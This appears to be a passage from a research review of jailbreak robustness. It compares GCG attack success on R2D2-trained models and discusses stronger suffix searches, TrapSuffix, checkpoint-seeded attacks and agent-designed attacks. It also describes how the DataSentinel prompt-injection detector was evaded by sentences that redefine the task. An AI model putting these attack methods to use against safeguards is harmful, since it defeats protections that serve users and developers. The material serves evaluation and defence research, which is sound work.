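Removing the refusal feature had the opposite effect in the ReFAT experiments, where it made models comply with harmful requests. A possible explanation is that the direction in layer 0 carries information that later layers need to recognize a request as safe. Without it, a model that R2D2 had trained to refuse when in doubt would refuse nearly everything. The control, which was not trained to do this, fits that explanation. Removing three directions from it at update 500 raised refusals of safe prompts only from 7.6% to 10.0% and lowered the attack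 success rate from 57.8% to 48.8%.

Removing one direction at update 500 nearly eliminated successful replayed attacks and added 14 points of over-refusal. This result may overstate the protection, because changing the activations could break old suffixes in the same way that changing the weights does. Lan and colleagues present the edits as a way to analyse the model and do not propose them as a defence.

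At update 50, removing three directions cut refusals of safe prompts from 100% to 0%, but every answer to the 60 harmless prompts was empty or nonsensical. Counting only refusals would have made it look as if the removal had fixed over-refusal.

### 61.3% compared with HarmBench's 5.5%

Mazeika and colleagues reported a GCG success rate of 5.5% on their own R2D2 model, or 5.9% by the figure in their text. It was not a fluke of one evaluation, because other teams that ran GCG on the released weights got between 0% and 7.8%. The training recipes look nearly the same, so either the two models came out differently or the attacks on them differed in strength. The known differences are:

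| | Mazeika and colleagues | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | Unclear, possibly all | LoRA in the attention layers |
| Weights of the away, toward and harmless losses | 1, 1, 1 in the published algorithm | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| Away loss | Whole string in the published formula | Per token, with a cut-off |
| GCG used for testing | HarmBench's version | Steps and candidates not given |
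| Judge | HarmBench's classifier, with a separate check for copyright | A HarmBench judge |
| Training runs | One | One (seed 42) |

Halving the away and toward losses should make a model refuse less, and the rerun's final model did refuse less. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because regenerated GCG succeeded on 41.5% of harmful requests even at update 250, when the rerun refused 66.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. The released model left exactly the same share of those prompts unanswered in *MixAT*'s tests.

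AutoDAN succeeded on 21.1% of requests against the released model in the circuit-breakers paper and a similar 27.0% in the rerun, so the rerun's final model does not seem to be much worse at refusing in general. But GCG's success rate was 7.8% in the circuit-breakers paper and 61.3% in the rerun. Either the rerun's model failed to acquire the released model's particular resistance to GCG, or it faced a much stronger GCG attack.

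A stronger attack is quite possible, since GCG's results can depend heavily on the implementation's settings. In *Sockpuppetting*, GCG worked about as well as sending the plain prompt on Gemma and Llama-3.1. The paper suggests that its early-stopping rule, which ends a search after several steps without progress, may be partly responsible.

The judge is a less likely cause. HarmBench checks copyright requests separately, by looking for the protected text in the reply. Using the ordinary classifier for them would raise the success rate, but it is very unlikely to raise it by 55 points.

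Chance could also play a part. GCG's success rate on models that other teams trained with R2D2 ranged from below 3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 35.7% on Danube3-4B. These are different base models, but the spread suggests that the recipe does not reliably produce the released model's level of robustness. Lan and colleagues caution that their results may depend on the LoRA configuration, the training budget and the seed.

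The cause is still unclear, but running the same regenerated attack on the released weights would separate the two main possibilities. If it also succeeded on about 60% of requests there, the attack would explain the difference. If it failed, the difference would have to come from the training.

### When the search fails

The rerun is also a reason to re-examine GCG's low success rates against the released model. GCG may fail because working suffixes are extremely rare, or because they exist but its search cannot find them. A better search would help an attacker only in the second case.

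R2D2's training rewards a model equally for becoming more robust and for having gradients that poorly predict which tokens an attack should try, because either change lowers the losses on the pool of suffixes.

One recent defence tries to make the search fail on purpose. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, choose a set of trap tokens and build pairs of suffixes. *S* consists of random tokens, and *S*′ is the same suffix with some trap tokens swapped in. If ℓ is the attacker's loss, two of the terms that they minimize are

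$$\max\big(0,\; \ell(S') - \ell(S) + \gamma\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell(S')$$

The first term is zero once the loss on the trap suffix is lower than the loss on the random one by a margin of γ, so minimizing it draws the search toward trap tokens. The second rewards a high loss on the trap suffix, which keeps the target string unlikely even there. A search that always keeps the best candidate would settle on trap tokens. If it does find a working suffix, that suffix should contain trap tokens that identify it as an attack.

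Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 0.01% across a range of suffix attacks, and say that the defence still works when the attacker knows the trap tokens. If tested only with GCG, their model would look at least as robust as R2D2, although it was trained without searching for working suffixes.

Some of the effect could still be real robustness. Minimizing both terms also raises the attacker's loss on random suffixes, because that loss has to stay above another that is rising. But in Howe and colleagues' study of classifiers, training on random suffixes gave little protection against GCG, which makes it more plausible that much of the protection here comes from stalled searches.

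Direct evidence also shows that adversarial training can make suffixes harder to find without eliminating them. In the "purple" experiments of *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, each suffix took an average of 12 GPU-hours to optimize. The paper reports that GCG could still break hardened models without the extra search, but was less likely to. One of the trained models, based on Llama-2-Chat, was broken only when the researchers left out the chat template, so extra search did not overcome every defence.

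### Stronger searches as tests

A simple way to detect a failed search is to try a better one. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps GCG's basic step but divides the 500 steps among several searches instead of running one long one. It runs ten searches of 30 steps, picks the four most promising suffixes and continues each for 50 more. It chooses among suffixes partly by how well they work on the requests that are hardest to break.

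On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the success rate of a single shared suffix from 43.7% to 78.7%, averaged over three random seeds. The model and the number of steps were the same, so much of the model's apparent resistance to ordinary GCG was due to a weak search.

The suffix an attack starts from can matter just as much. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tests defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system reads. Its attack leaves the GCG algorithm unchanged, but uses checkpoints saved during the defence's fine-tuning to find better starting suffixes for the finished model. The attack succeeded 88% of the time, far more often than the other improvements to GCG in the same comparison.

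An attacker could do this only with access to the intermediate checkpoints, so it is mainly a tool for developers who want to audit their own models. It would suit R2D2 well because the persistent pool already carries suffixes from one version of the weights to the next, though with only about 40 search steps per start in the published run. An auditor could do the same with a full search at each checkpoint. Lan and colleagues saved the necessary checkpoints but do not plan to release them publicly because of the risk of misuse.

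*Claudini*, in which AI agents wrote and refined the search algorithms, suggests how much room for improvement is left. One target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model Meta researchers fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82% of 50 test cases, while the agents' best algorithms succeeded on all of them. The agents had developed these algorithms on other models, using the artificial task of making them output random strings of tokens, so the gain did not come from fitting the attack to this defence.

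On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the best attack success rate rose from 48% to 80%. In this case the agents developed the attacks on the target model itself, although they used a single harmful request and tested the attacks on 40 others.

None of these experiments attacked a chat model trained with GCG in the loop. The closest target in *Claudini* is Meta-SecAlign. *Claudini* calls it adversarially trained, but its training does not keep searching for new suffixes as the weights change. It is therefore not yet known whether a better search would find suffixes that break the released R2D2 model. Optimized embeddings broke that model far more often than GCG did, which is some evidence that it would, although embeddings are not limited to real tokens.

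### What happened to twelve other defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a search guided by language models, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against circuit breakers, an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench.

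They still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. By that standard, a low GCG success rate is weak evidence of robustness, even when the tester regenerates the attack. They also think a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. At HarmBench's speed, a single A100 can run 72 GCG searches in that time.

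R2D2 was not among the 12 defences, but it belongs to the one category that Nasr and colleagues exempt from their criticism. They write that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimized inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training. The work they cite for this is on image classifiers, where the search for attacks during training is much more reliable than GCG.

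The closest case they tested is *DataSentinel* (2025), a language model fine-tuned to detect prompt injection, with new attacks generated during training. The detector is told to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under inspection. If it fails to repeat the key, the system flags the text because it has presumably overridden the instruction.

*DataSentinel* had reported almost no missed attacks, even against GCG. Nasr and colleagues evaded its detector with ordinary sentences that redefined the task. One text told a model assigned to judge a message's sentiment to label the message as spam or normal instead, using sentiment as one of the clues. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and the detector did not flag the text.
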